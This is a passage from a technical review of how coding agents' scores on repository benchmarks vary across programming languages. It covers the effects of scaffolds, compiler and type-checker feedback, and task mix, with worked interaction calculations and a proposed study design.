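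Zheng and colleagues measured how much such trouble can lower scores. When GLM 5.1 had to write its patch as text in OpenClaw, 69% of the patches failed to apply to the project, and the model resolved 19.3% of tasks. When it edited the files directly and the test program extracted the patch, it resolved 71.2%. This 52-point difference is larger than any gap between languages in their results.

SWE-Compass has 2,000 tasks in ten languages. Xu and colleagues ran five models on it in two scaffolds, SWE-agent and Claude Code. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

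| Language | SWE-agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 52.7% | 60.0% | +7.3 |
| C# | 45.7% | 43.2% | −2.5 |
| Kotlin | 39.6% | 51.9% | +12.3 |
| C++ | 36.9% | 34.5% | −2.4 |
| JavaScript | 36.0% | 46.3% | +10.3 |
| Rust | 30.9% | 28.2% | −2.7 |
| C | 27.5% | 24.5% | −3.0 |
| Python | 26.3% | 23.5% | −2.8 |
| Go | 20.8% | 18.2% | −2.6 |
| TypeScript | 17.2% | 18.5% | +1.3 |

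C# scored higher than Kotlin in SWE-agent and lower in Claude Code, but the order of the languages otherwise barely changed. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rank correlation between MSWE-agent and MopenHands is 0.67, rising to 0.89 when TypeScript is excluded.

Even the large changes in the table may not be due to the languages themselves. Moving to Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4's Kotlin score by 12 points but lowered Qwen3-Coder-480B's by 17. If Claude Code simply suited Kotlin, it would have raised both scores.

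The comparison also gives a rough test of how much SWE-agent's edit check helps. As Xu and colleagues describe the scaffold, it still checks syntax only in Python files. If that check gave Python a large advantage, Python should have lost more than the other languages in the move to Claude Code. It lost 2.8 points, about as much as C, Rust and Go, and ranked eighth of ten in both scaffolds. This gives no sign of a large benefit, though the two scaffolds differ in many other ways.

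LoLBench shows a similar reversal, but it is based on very few tasks. With Claude Opus 5, Claude Code resolved eight of the 25 Python tasks and OpenCode resolved two. On the seven C and C++ tasks, OpenCode resolved one and Claude Code none. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that different scaffolds suit different languages. OpenCode's lead in C and C++ is a single task, though it also passed more of the tests in those languages, 65.4% against 59.4%.

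The scaffold can change the overall score. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, Qwen 3.6-flash resolved 38.5% of tasks in the GenericAgent scaffold and 62.8% in Hermes. These figures combine all the languages, so they do not show whether the order of the languages changed. Hermes, which can check edits with language servers, had the highest score with all three models, about two points ahead of OpenClaw each time. But the test runs blocked internet access, which Hermes needs to install a language server, so its lead may be unrelated to diagnostics.

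### Explanations that nobody tested

Some benchmark authors attribute score differences between languages to compilers and type systems. Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claims, in *APEX-SWE*. They gave eleven models 100 faults to diagnose from a running system's logs, developer chats and code, without a failing test. The agents had a shell and file tools. The scores are averages over three runs.

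| Language | Tasks | Average of 11 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25 | 27.3% | 32.0% | 45.3% |
| Go | 30 | 20.4% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| C++ | 10 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 43.3% |
| TypeScript | 25 | 12.1% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| Java | 10 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 30.0% |

Kottamasu and colleagues suggest that Python did well because agents can run imperfect code and learn from the errors. They credit Go's score partly to its "compile-time feedback", but say that TypeScript's strict type checking "limits the feedback loop during debugging". They did not test either explanation, as they could have by withholding compiler output in one version of the experiment.

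The two explanations are also hard to reconcile. A type error prevents a Go program from compiling, but it does not normally stop the agent from running a TypeScript program. If strict checking hindered debugging, it should have done so at least as much in Go. Compilation errors made up only 6% of the signs of failure that the researchers identified across all five languages.

The differences may instead reflect which tasks were chosen and how few there were. Java had ten tasks, all from a publishing platform called Halo, and Kottamasu and colleagues attribute the low Java score to Halo's unusual style of asynchronous programming. Java's average of 10% is equivalent to solving one of the ten tasks. The 15-point gap between Python and TypeScript has a standard error of up to 11 points, because each of those languages has only 25 tasks. Running each task three times does not reduce the uncertainty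 that comes from having so few tasks.

*Multi-SWE-bench* attributes Python's lead to easier tasks, methods designed for Python, and the complexity of other languages, but it does not measure these separately. Its account of language complexity wrongly lists Go among languages with manual memory management, although Go frees memory automatically. It also groups TypeScript with JavaScript as dynamically typed, although TypeScript adds type checks.

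Xu and colleagues suggest that scores depend more on how predictable a language's tools are, and how easily an agent can use them to find a fault, than on how hard the code is to write. This would fit the high scores for Java and Kotlin, but not the gap between JavaScript and TypeScript. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.0% in JavaScript and 17.2% in TypeScript, even though TypeScript's compiler reports more faults. The two scores come from different projects, so the gap does not show that type checking does harm.

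The mix of tasks in SWE-Compass also complicates the comparison. The same model scored 24.5% on bug fixes in SWE-agent and 56.8% on questions about existing code, so a language with more bug fixes among its tasks would tend to score lower. Xu and colleagues think Python's modest rank is partly due to the difficult bug fixes they took from earlier benchmarks.

Go trails Python in the OpenClaw results, SWE-rebench V2, LoLBench, APEX-SWE and *Multi-SWE-bench*, and the two are about level in SWE-Compass when averaged over the ten models that ran in SWE-agent. Go might be expected to do better than this if compiler feedback gave agents a large advantage, since its tests cannot run until the code compiles. Its compiler may still help, because these comparisons cannot show how agents would have done on the same Go tasks without it.

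## Does adding such feedback narrow the gap between languages?

Nobody appears to have run the same agent on repository tasks in several languages with and without compiler or language-server feedback. On small programs, feedback helped slightly more in Rust than in Python, and repeatedly giving GPT-5 compiler errors and failed tests closed most of the gap between its scores in Python and Idris, a rarely used language. The closest repository experiment added run-time traces instead of compiler output, and scores rose about as much in Python as in Java, Ruby, C and C++.

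### A difference of two differences

Suppose an agent's Java score rises from 20% to 30% when it receives compiler errors. The feedback helped in Java, but Python's score might have risen just as much with comparable reports from a type checker. Measuring the change in the gap takes four scores, one for each language with the feedback and one without. The feedback-by-language interaction is

interaction = (Java with − Java without) − (Python with − Python without).

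Rearranging the terms gives

interaction = (Python without − Java without) − (Python with − Java with),

which is the old gap minus the new one. If Python is ahead both times, a positive interaction means that the gap narrows by that many points. If Java is ahead, as it was in the OpenClaw results, a positive interaction widens the gap.

Measuring whether feedback narrows the gap between two languages requires four scores, one for each language with and without feedback. Claims about feedback often rest on only two of them. Kottamasu and colleagues, for instance, attribute the 17.3-point gap between Python and Java on their benchmark to the availability of run-time feedback, but they have only one score per language, so they cannot calculate how much feedback changes the gap.

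The gap can also grow in points while shrinking as a ratio. If Java rises from 20% to 30% while Python rises from 60% to 75%, the interaction is 10 − 15 = −5, and the gap grows from 40 points to 45. But Java's score goes from a third of Python's to 40% of it, so the gap narrows as a ratio. Python improves much more by share of failures removed, at 37.5% against Java's 12.5%.

Percentage points are the easiest of these measures to interpret, because they count the extra tasks solved per hundred. But a language that starts at 90% can gain at most ten points, so almost any effective method will narrow its lead.

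### Small programs in several languages

*PROBE* (2026) comes closest to testing directly whether feedback narrows the gap. It gave models feedback on their first attempts at programs in languages including Python, C, C++ and Rust. The share of tasks solved in one attempt rose by 4 percentage points in Python and 6 in Rust, which started lower, so the gap between them narrowed by 2 points, or by 1 to 3 allowing for rounding. With five attempts, the gains were 5 points in Python and 6 in Rust.

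Compilation errors fell by 8 points in Rust, 5 in C++ and 4 in C. The researchers suggest that Rust gained most because it started lowest and because its compiler gives detailed messages. The experiment does not separate these two reasons, and the first would apply to any language that started low, whatever its compiler reported.

Giving two languages comparable feedback is also hard. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) gave models faulty programs to repair, along with either a tool's report or only the request "The code is wrong. Please fix it." Models had one attempt per program in both cases, so the difference in results comes from the report and not from extra tries.

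| Language and model | Tool | Repaired with report | Repaired with generic request | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, GPT-4o | Pylint | 54.1% | 57.5% | −3.4 |
| Java, GPT-4o-mini | Java compiler | 94% | 92% | +2 |
| Python, GPT-4o | pytest | 60.4% | 57.5% | +2.9 |
| Java, GPT-4o-mini | JUnit | 82% | 86% | −4 |

Subtracting the Python differences from the Java ones gives +5.4 points for the linter and compiler reports and −6.9 for the test reports. Neither number means much, because the models and faults differ between the languages and the Java differences amount to one and two programs out of 50. Lalonde and colleagues also reject a direct comparison.

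Their explanation for the test results is still useful. JUnit's failure messages are often terse, while pytest, its Python counterpart, usually shows more about what went wrong. Test feedback can therefore contain very different amounts of information in the two languages. The same is true of what they call compiler feedback, which came from a linter in Python and a compiler in Java.

The Java faults were also easy to find without a compiler, so a compiler message about them adds little. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and repaired the faults, and 92% of those that stopped a program compiling were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket.

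*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) tested the same feedback loop in Python and Java. Four models attempted programming puzzles from LeetCode and could receive compiler errors, run-time errors and failed test cases for up to ten rounds. But Python led Java by only 0.9 to 1.8 points on the first attempt, so there was hardly any gap to narrow. The models' sampling settings also differed between the single attempts and the loop, so any improvement is harder to attribute to the feedback.

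Another experiment compared the same language with and without type checking. In March 2026, for *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Endoh had Claude Opus 4.6 write a small version of the version-control program Git 20 times in each of several settings, including plain Python, type-annotated Python with mypy, plain Ruby, and Ruby with the type checker Steep.

All the Python and Ruby runs passed their tests, so type checking could not raise the success rate. It raised the average cost, from $0.38 to $0.57 in Python and from $0.36 to $0.84 in Ruby. The model had to write type annotations as well as respond to the checker, and Endoh suggests that it may also be less proficient with Steep, the Ruby checker, than with mypy, the Python one. The result is weak evidence about larger projects, where a change in one file can break another.

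### GPT-5 in Idris

Idris is a functional language with an unusually strict type system, in which a type can depend on a value, such as the length of a list. GitHub has 2,275 Idris repositories, compared with more than 24 million for Python. In *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, Li and Krishnamachari (2026) asked GPT-5 to solve 56 Idris exercises from Exercism, a programming practice website. They then tried several kinds of help on the exercises it failed.

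| Help | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 22 |
| Exercism's error messages, one round | 27 |
| Exercism's error messages, up to five rounds | 27 |
| A manual of common errors, written by GPT-5 | 30 |
| The Idris reference manual | 34 |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

The starting score may really be 23 solved exercises, because the paper also reports 33 unsolved exercises and a gain of 31 from the last method. Either way, the score rose from about 40% to 96%.

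GPT-5 solved 45 of 50 exercises in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang, another fairly uncommon language. In these two languages it had one attempt at each exercise and no feedback. Because the languages were not treated equally, exactly how the effect of feedback varies between them is unknown.

Python's score, however, started so high that the same feedback had limited room to raise it. Of the 50 exercises Python and Idris share, GPT-5 solved at most 23 in Idris at first and at least 48 with the feedback loop. Python led by at least 22 exercises at the start, and its lead would have been at most two at the end even if GPT-5 had used the same loop to solve all 50 in Python. The gap would therefore have narrowed by at least 40 percentage points. By the same reasoning, Erlang's lead would have shrunk by at least 10 of the 47 exercises it shares with Idris, or about 21 points.

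It is less clear how much of this came from compiler feedback. The loop also included failed tests and allowed up to 20 rounds, and GPT-5 was never tested on retrying without error messages. Li and Krishnamachari found that the hardest exercises took many rounds of compiler errors followed by a few rounds of test failures, which suggests that compiler feedback mattered most.

Exercism's messages also seem to have included compiler errors, but the score was only 27 after five rounds of them. Five rounds may have been too few, since the researchers' fitted line puts a 30-line solution at about eight attempts in the longer loop.

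Although Idris is strictly typed, GPT-5's first attempts produced only 11 type mismatches, compared with 123 errors about undefined names and 111 about expressions that the compiler could interpret in more than one way. GPT-5 was using functions and syntax that Idris did not have, and the compiler's error messages helped it correct them. All its Python solutions ran, so it had no such errors to fix there.

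The experiment therefore gives good evidence that an automatic repair loop can close a gap caused by unfamiliarity with a language. Models are more familiar with Java, Go and Rust, having seen far more code in them. An agent in a large Java project may still be unfamiliar with the project's own classes, and a compiler could help with that, but the exercises did not test this.

### A Java agent with Java tools

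Agents that use compiler or language-server feedback on repository tasks have mostly been tested in one language at a time. *openJiuwen* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that receives language-server diagnostics automatically. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent resolved 82.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are all in Python. The researchers left detailed tests of the agent's separate parts to future work.

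IBM took the opposite approach and built an agent mainly for Java. Ganhotra, Serhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Java Code Repository Issues with iSWE Agent*, divide the work between two agents. The first finds the code to change. It has seven tools that look up files, classes, methods and other symbols, and trace inheritance and function calls. The second edits the code, and its tool checks each proposed edit in this order:

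1. It checks the edit's format and looks for the text to be replaced.
2. It runs a simple Java linter.
3. It compiles the project in a container that has the project's dependencies.

If a check fails, the agent sees the error and tries again. It stops when an edit passes all three checks. It has no shell and does not run tests.

The compiler is included partly because Java linters catch less than Python linters. Ganhotra and colleagues point out that Java linters need not look for mistakes the compiler already reports. An experiment that gave every language only a linter would therefore give Java weaker feedback than Python.

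They tested iSWE on the Java parts of two benchmarks, *Multi-SWE-bench* and SWE-PolyBench, which has repository tasks in four languages.

| Java tasks | Agent | Model | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-SWE-bench*, 128 | iSWE | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 (33.6%) |
| *Multi-SWE-bench*, 128 | iSWE | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 (25.0%) |
| *Multi-SWE-bench*, 128 | MSWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 (23.4%) |
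| *Multi-SWE-bench*, 128 | MopenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 (21.9%) |
| SWE-PolyBench, 165 | iSWE | Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (33.3%) |
| SWE-PolyBench, 165 | iSWE | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 (29.1%) |

The three results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come closest to a comparison with and without the Java tools. iSWE resolved two more tasks than MSWE-agent and four more than MopenHands, differences that chance could easily explain. The other two agents also had a shell, so they may have compiled their code anyway.

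The comparison may be slightly unfair to iSWE. For 49 of the 128 tasks, the benchmark supplies the names of new classes or methods that the tests expect. Ganhotra and colleagues hid these names from iSWE because they did not know whether the other agents had used them. iSWE cost $1.21 per task, compared with $3.72 for MSWE-agent and $2.59 for MopenHands.

The researchers also ran the first agent with ordinary shell commands in place of its Java tools, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. It found 62% of the files that needed changing, about the same as the 63% it found with the Java tools, but each task cost $2.06 instead of $1.77.

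The iSWE paper does not report a run without the compiler, although iSWE has a setting to turn it off. The compiler's effect may have been small with this model. The editing agent averaged 1.7 turns per task, so the checks rejected fewer than one edit per task on average, and some of those rejections may have been for badly formatted edits.

Even a clear gain from iSWE would not have shown that the gap between Java and Python narrowed, because there was no equivalent agent for Python. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MSWE-agent scored 22 points higher on Python than on Java. Replacing its Java score with iSWE's would reduce that lead by 1.6 points, but only if specialised tools left the Python score unchanged.

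### Run-time traces in four language groups

*DAIRA* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares the same model with and without an added source of feedback in several languages. Its agent extends SWE-agent with run-time traces. The agent writes a script that reproduces the bug and runs it under a tracer, which records function calls, return values and exceptions as the program runs. The model turns this record into a short report with a tree of the calls, and the agent uses the report to find the fault.

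A compiler can find errors in code that no test reaches, but a trace describes only the code that ran. DAIRA therefore cannot show what compiler feedback would do, though its design allows the interaction to be calculated. The results below are for DeepSeek V3.2.

| Language | Tasks | SWE-agent | DAIRA | Gain in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 500 | 327 (65.4%) | 371 (74.2%) | 8.8 | 25% |
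| C and C++ | 42 | 24 (57.1%) | 27 (64.3%) | 7.1 | 17% |
| Ruby | 44 | 25 (56.8%) | 28 (63.6%) | 6.8 | 16% |
| Java | 43 | 22 (51.2%) | 25 (58.1%) | 7.0 | 14% |

Liu and colleagues published only percentages for each language, so the task counts come from *SWE-Trail*, which used the same benchmark for the languages other than Python. With these counts, every percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks, and the overall averages also match, at 398 and 451 of 629 tasks. The gain outside Python is therefore exactly three tasks in each group.

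For Java, the interaction is

(58.14 − 51.16) − (74.20 − 65.40) = 6.98 − 8.80 = −1.82.

Python's lead over Java grew from 14.2 points to 16.1 after feedback was added. The ratio of Java's score to Python's barely changed, from 0.782 to 0.784. Feedback removed a considerably larger share of Python's failures than of Java's.

One more solved task in Java would have raised its gain to 9.3 points and made the interaction positive, and one more in Ruby or in C and C++ would also have made the interaction positive for that group. The three groups combined gained nine solved tasks out of 129, which again gives an interaction of −1.8 points. If two runs disagree on about 12% of tasks, as SWE-agent's repeated runs did, the standard error of that interaction is about 3.4 points, so the traces could have done anything from narrowing the gap by 5 points to widening it by 9.

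Liu and colleagues emphasise that the relative improvements were similar in all four groups, at 12.0% to 13.6%. That consistency is partly luck, since solving one more Java task would have raised the improvement in Java from 13.6% to 18.2%. Scores in such small groups can also change a lot for other reasons. Two versions of the model trained for *SWE-Trail* differed by 12 points in C but by less than one point in Java, although only three of the 300 issues used to collect training examples were in C.

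The Python tasks also come from a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and the gain from traces depended on how hard a task was. In Python, DAIRA added 6.7 points on tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes to repair and 10.3 points on those estimated to take 15 minutes to an hour. A different mix of easy and hard tasks could therefore make the gain differ by a few points between languages even if the language itself had no effect. Xu's test of language servers had a similar problem, because the gain depended on how ambiguous a project's names were.

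Not all of DAIRA's gain comes from the traces. Liu and colleagues also changed the instructions so that the agent investigates the bug by running code before it edits anything. Without the tracer, the Python score was 68.2%, which is 2.8 points above SWE-agent's. With raw traces instead of reports, it was 65.8%. They tested these versions only in Python, so the contribution of the traces could differ in Java or C++.

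### Fix commits at one company

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) is a case study from Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, that covers ordinary work instead of benchmark tasks. It follows one developer for two 28-day periods. In the first, the developer used Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in Claude Code. In the second, the developer used GLM-5.1 and 5.2, somewhat weaker models, in OpenCode. The GLM models ran in compressed form on the company's own hardware.

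The study counted a commit as a fix if its message contained "fix", "bug", "issue", "patch" or "correct". After the switch, the share of fixes rose in both of the project's main languages.

| Language | Fix commits with Claude | Fix commits with GLM | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 46 of 95 (48.4%) | 198 of 228 (86.8%) | 38.4 |
| TypeScript | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 50 of 79 (63.3%) | 21.6 |

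The researchers suggest that TypeScript's compiler immediately reported some of the weaker model's mistakes, so the agent fixed them before they needed a separate commit. If so, compiler feedback might limit the harm a weaker model's mistakes do to a project.

Chance alone could explain the 16.8-point difference between the two increases, which has a standard error of 10.6 points if every commit is treated as independent. The true uncertainty is greater because commits are not independent, as a fix that fails often leads to another fix.

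Nobody tested the same setup with and without the feedback either. The model, its compression, the scaffold and the period all changed together. Python also had type checking throughout, because the company ran mypy before developers could upload their work. One of the study's examples of a GLM mistake is a Python type error that mypy caught.

The kinds of fixes do not fit the explanation very well. Only 49 of the 275 fix commits in the GLM period concerned syntax, types, imports or the misuse of other code's functions. Even if all 49 were in Python, fixes would still make up 83% of Python commits after removing them, 35 percentage points more than in the Claude period. But the study counted any fix that matched none of its keywords as a logical error, so the real number of type errors may be higher.

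The work in the two languages also differed, with TypeScript used for the project's user interfaces and Python for its servers. The developer was the study's first author and knew what it was measuring. A commit would count as a fix if its message merely mentioned an issue, so habits in writing messages could affect the result.

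## What does a score difference say about the model's competence?

A score gap between two languages on repository tasks is weak evidence of how well the model knows either one. Each score depends on the model, the scaffold, the language and the set of tasks, and a comparison between languages usually changes at least two of these at once. When researchers have given models the same small programming problems in several languages, the gaps have been small for strong models and have come largely from code that does not compile.

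At launch, SWE-bench Multilingual had 300 tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in SWE-agent, resolved 43% of them, compared with 63% of SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench team saw room for improvement in languages other than Python. The 20-point gap could come from harder tasks, weaker knowledge of the other languages, poorer feedback or a mix of these, because the tasks differed as well as the languages, and SWE-agent's edit check covers only Python files.

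### Four sources of a gap

The tasks may simply be harder in one language. *ContextBench* (2026) gives a rough measure of this for 1,136 repair tasks, because experts marked the existing code that an agent needs to see for each one. Dividing its totals by the number of tasks gives these averages:

| Language | Tasks | Files needed per task | Lines needed per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 512 | 3.0 | 225 |
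| TypeScript | 119 | 4.5 | 341 |
| JavaScript | 153 | 5.4 | 575 |
| Go | 104 | 6.5 | 688 |
| Java | 57 | 4.6 | 861 |

An agent has to find about three times as much code for a Go task as for a Python task. Go's wordier style explains only part of this, since the Go program in Endoh's Git experiment was 1.4 times as long as the Python one.

A model may also have seen less of one language in training. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) gives this as the likely reason models did better in Python and Java than in Go and C++, but does not test it. HackerNoon's *Comparing LLMs Coding Abilities Across Programming Languages* comes closer to a test. Five models attempted the same 321 LeetCode problems in MySQL and Oracle SQL, two mostly interchangeable dialects of the database language SQL. LeetCode has 15 times as many published solutions for MySQL, and the models scored 10 to 19 points higher in it. They may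 have memorised some of those solutions, which would raise their MySQL scores without any better knowledge of the dialect.

A model that writes worse Go because it was trained on less Go is less competent in Go, and its score should be lower. Harder Go tasks, however, would lower its score even if it were as competent in Go as in other languages.

Feedback, in contrast, raises a score without changing what the model knows, and some languages' tools give more of it than others.

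A type error lowers a model's score more in compiled languages, because one such error can stop every test from running, while a Python patch with the same mistake may pass.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model repairs the same faults in Python and Rust and is equally good at both. The logic is right in half of all patches and, independently, 20% contain a type error. Tests expose half of those errors in Python and all of them in Rust. A patch passes if its logic is right and the tests expose no type error, so the scores are

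Python: 0.5 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.5) = 45%

Rust: 0.5 × (1 − 0.20 × 1) = 40%.

Now suppose that a type checker or compiler reports the errors and the agent repairs 80% of them. Only 4% of patches still contain one, which gives

Python: 0.5 × (1 − 0.04 × 0.5) = 49%

Rust: 0.5 × (1 − 0.04 × 1) = 48%.

| Feedback | Python | Rust | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | Python by 5 points |
| Both languages | 49% | 48% | Python by 1 point |
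| Rust only | 45% | 48% | Rust by 3 points |

The model is the same in every row, but a reader might conclude that it was better at Rust from the last row alone, or worse from the first.

Without feedback, Python's five-point lead comes entirely from faulty patches. In both languages, 40% of patches have the right logic and no type error. In Python, another 5% have the right logic but contain a type error that no test reaches, so the benchmark counts them as successes.

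The size of the gap depends on the assumption that type errors and faulty logic are independent. If type errors occurred only in patches with faulty logic, both languages would score 50% with or without feedback. If they occurred only in patches with correct logic, Python would score 40% and Rust 30% without feedback.

### The same problems in several languages

*PROBE* gave six models the same 1,651 programming problems in five languages, so its results can be used to check the example. The table shows the share of test outcomes that were passes when the models received no feedback. The last column, calculated from the published rates, leaves out the Rust programs that did not compile.

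| Model | Python passes | Rust passes | Rust, did not compile | Rust passes among compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 67% | 6% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57% | 55% | 6% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44% | 34% | 29% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41% | 31% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38% | 24% | 42% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 36% | 25% | 31% | 36% |

Counting only programs that compiled, every model did about as well in Rust as in Python, or slightly better. This comparison slightly favors Rust, because compilation failed more often on hard problems, so the remaining programs were for easier ones. Still, most of the gap seems to come from code that broke Rust's rules rather than from worse algorithms.

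Rust code that fails to compile shows a real lack of competence in Rust. But the score gap between Python and Rust may exaggerate it, because a Python program with a comparable mistake can still run and pass some of its tests.

The hypothetical repair rate of 80% is too high for these now-old models. Two rounds of feedback reduced their Rust compilation failures by 8 percentage points from an average of 23%, or about a third. The newer models in Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues' Rust experiment eliminated about 70% of their compilation failures, but they had many more attempts.

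In *PROBE*, a problem's difficulty affected scores more than the programming language did. GPT-4.1-mini solved 77% of the easiest problems in one attempt and 20% of the hardest, while its Python and Rust scores differed by three points.

Other matched tests also use small programs. *Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation* (2025) lists several, including HumanEval-X and MultiPL-E. It reports that models consistently do better on them in Python, Java and JavaScript than in Rust, Julia, Haskell and Perl. *Cross-Model Cross-Language AI Coding Agent Performance* (2026) had three models write the same parallel textbook algorithms in Julia, Python and C++.

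A task used to compare languages can be too easy to reveal a difference in the model's competence. Endoh compared 13 languages, testing two of them both with and without an added type checker. Only 3 of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Excluding the runs with an added checker, the average cost still ranged from $0.36 in Ruby to $0.74 in C and Haskell. Endoh, who helps develop Ruby, acknowledges a possible bias and notes that some languages needed project files that a short Ruby or Python script does not.

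*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) looked more closely at what agents do. Five models each worked on 100 problems once in Java, OCaml, Python and Rust, which produced 2,000 runs. A language model then sorted every action into one of 12 categories. The programming language significantly affected how many tokens the agent wrote, even after the researchers controlled for difficulty. The same method could be used on repository tasks to show how often agents compile their work.

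### How much of a score belongs to the scaffold?

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, separated models from scaffolds using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. They split an agent's ability into two parts:

log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

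The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The formula predicted results well for new pairs of models and scaffolds that had appeared only separately in the data used to fit it.

The formula assumes that a good scaffold helps every model equally, but *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found that the benefit depends on the model. For example, a scaffold from the software company EPAM did better than Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worse with GPT-4o. Six of the paper's nine tests for such differences were statistically significant.

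*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) largely reconciles the two findings by adding a term for each pair of model and scaffold. It analyzes 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, but 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so most runs cannot separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap, the model accounts for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the pair for 5%. The scaffold's share is uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the model accounts for 91%, the scaffold for 5% and the pair for 4%.

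The scaffold can change a score a lot even if it accounts for only a small share of the variation. Its share looks small on these leaderboards because they include models of very different strength. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across scaffolds, a range of almost 30 percentage points. The choice of scaffold doesn't explain all of that range, because three submissions of this model in EPAM's scaffold alone ranged from 198 to 314.

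The scaffold seems to matter less with stronger models. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) measured how often a model had the same outcome on a task in two scaffolds, and found 71% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 93% for Claude Opus 4.5. Part of the increase comes from higher solve rates alone, because two agents that solve most tasks will agree on most tasks.

These analyses of SWE-bench Verified cannot show whether a scaffold favours one language, because all the benchmark's tasks are in Python. The choice of scaffold could matter little in Python and much more in other languages. On *Multi-SWE-bench*, for example, the order of TypeScript and Rust reversed between the two ports.

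### A fixed scaffold or the best tools?

One way to compare models is to run them all in the same simple scaffold, so that differences in their scores cannot come from differences between scaffolds. SWE-bench's *Multilingual Leaderboard* uses a standardised environment for this reason, and readers can filter SWE-bench Verified results to show only those from mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold built around a shell. Bulut's results suggest that using a single scaffold loses little information about a model's ability. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, models' ability in the benchmark's own reference scaffold correlated at 0.95 with their ability as estimated from other scaffolds.

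A fixed scaffold does not make a comparison between languages fully neutral, because the feedback an agent gets still depends on the language. The same shell gives it a full type check in a Rust project but hardly any in a Python project without annotations.

The opposite approach is to give each language the best tools that its programmers normally use, as IBM did for Java with iSWE. The resulting score is closer to what a user of the agent can expect. It may also be fairer to the model. Ge and colleagues caution that model and scaffold abilities may stop being independent as companies train more models together with specialised scaffolds, and a model trained this way could do worse in a neutral scaffold.

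But a score gap between languages would then partly reflect how much work went into each language's tools. If a scaffold ran in only one language, no analysis could separate its effect from the language's. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes the same problem for scaffolds that appear on only one benchmark, and addresses it by relying on scaffolds that appear on several.

A third approach is to report both. *Open-SWE-Traces* gives each of its models two scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, one for each port, each averaged over three runs. On LoLBench, Peng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 resolved 14% of tasks in both mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code, but it passed 53% of the new-feature tests in Claude Code and 45% in mini-SWE-agent, and the Claude Code runs cost about a third as much. Reporting both costs more, but it is best for comparing languages, because a gap that appears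 in only one scaffold is unlikely to come from the model alone.

### Is a compiler an unfair aid?

A compiler is better seen as part of the language, because Rust's type rules help define what a Rust program is and the benchmark has to compile the code before testing it. As the invented example shows, Rust code loses points for type errors that Python's tests can miss. Compiler feedback gives the agent a chance to fix those errors before the code is scored, as a Rust developer would.

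Scores with feedback are better evidence of what a model can do, but they can hide differences in how well models know a language. A model that writes valid Rust on the first attempt knows the language better than one that needs ten rounds of errors, yet their scores with feedback may be identical. Performance without feedback is still worth measuring because it is better evidence of what a model knows.

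Python has no exact equivalent, because mypy finds few errors in code without type annotations. Adding annotations first would make the feedback more comparable, but it would also change the task by making the code easier to understand.

Using a compiler well also takes skill. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested agents in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, two deliberately awkward languages, and limited how often they could run their code. With a higher limit, Claude Opus 4.6 solved more problems in both languages, and Sonnet 4.6 solved more in Befunge-98. Agents that solved almost nothing with three runs per problem still solved almost nothing when allowed many more runs.

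Deciding to run the compiler is also a competence, but it depends on the prompt, the turn limit and the installed tools as well as the model. If an agent scores much higher when it gets compiler reports automatically than when it has to request the same reports, it is probably failing to request them, although the difference could also arise because automatic reports arrive sooner.

### A study that could separate the sources

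No published study appears to combine everything needed to separate these sources on repository tasks. Such a study would have six main parts.

1. Every task exists in every language. Libraries that implement the same standard, such as Markdown parsers, could provide them. Researchers would plant the same fault in each version and check the repairs with the same inputs and expected outputs.
2. Every language has runs with and without compiler or type-checker reports, and with the same number of attempts. In Rust, the test command also prints compiler errors, so in the runs without reports the scaffold would have to replace them with a bare notice of failure.
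3. Several models work in one scaffold. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) identifies details to hold constant, including the set of tools, the agent's working loop and the way the scaffold shortens a long history.
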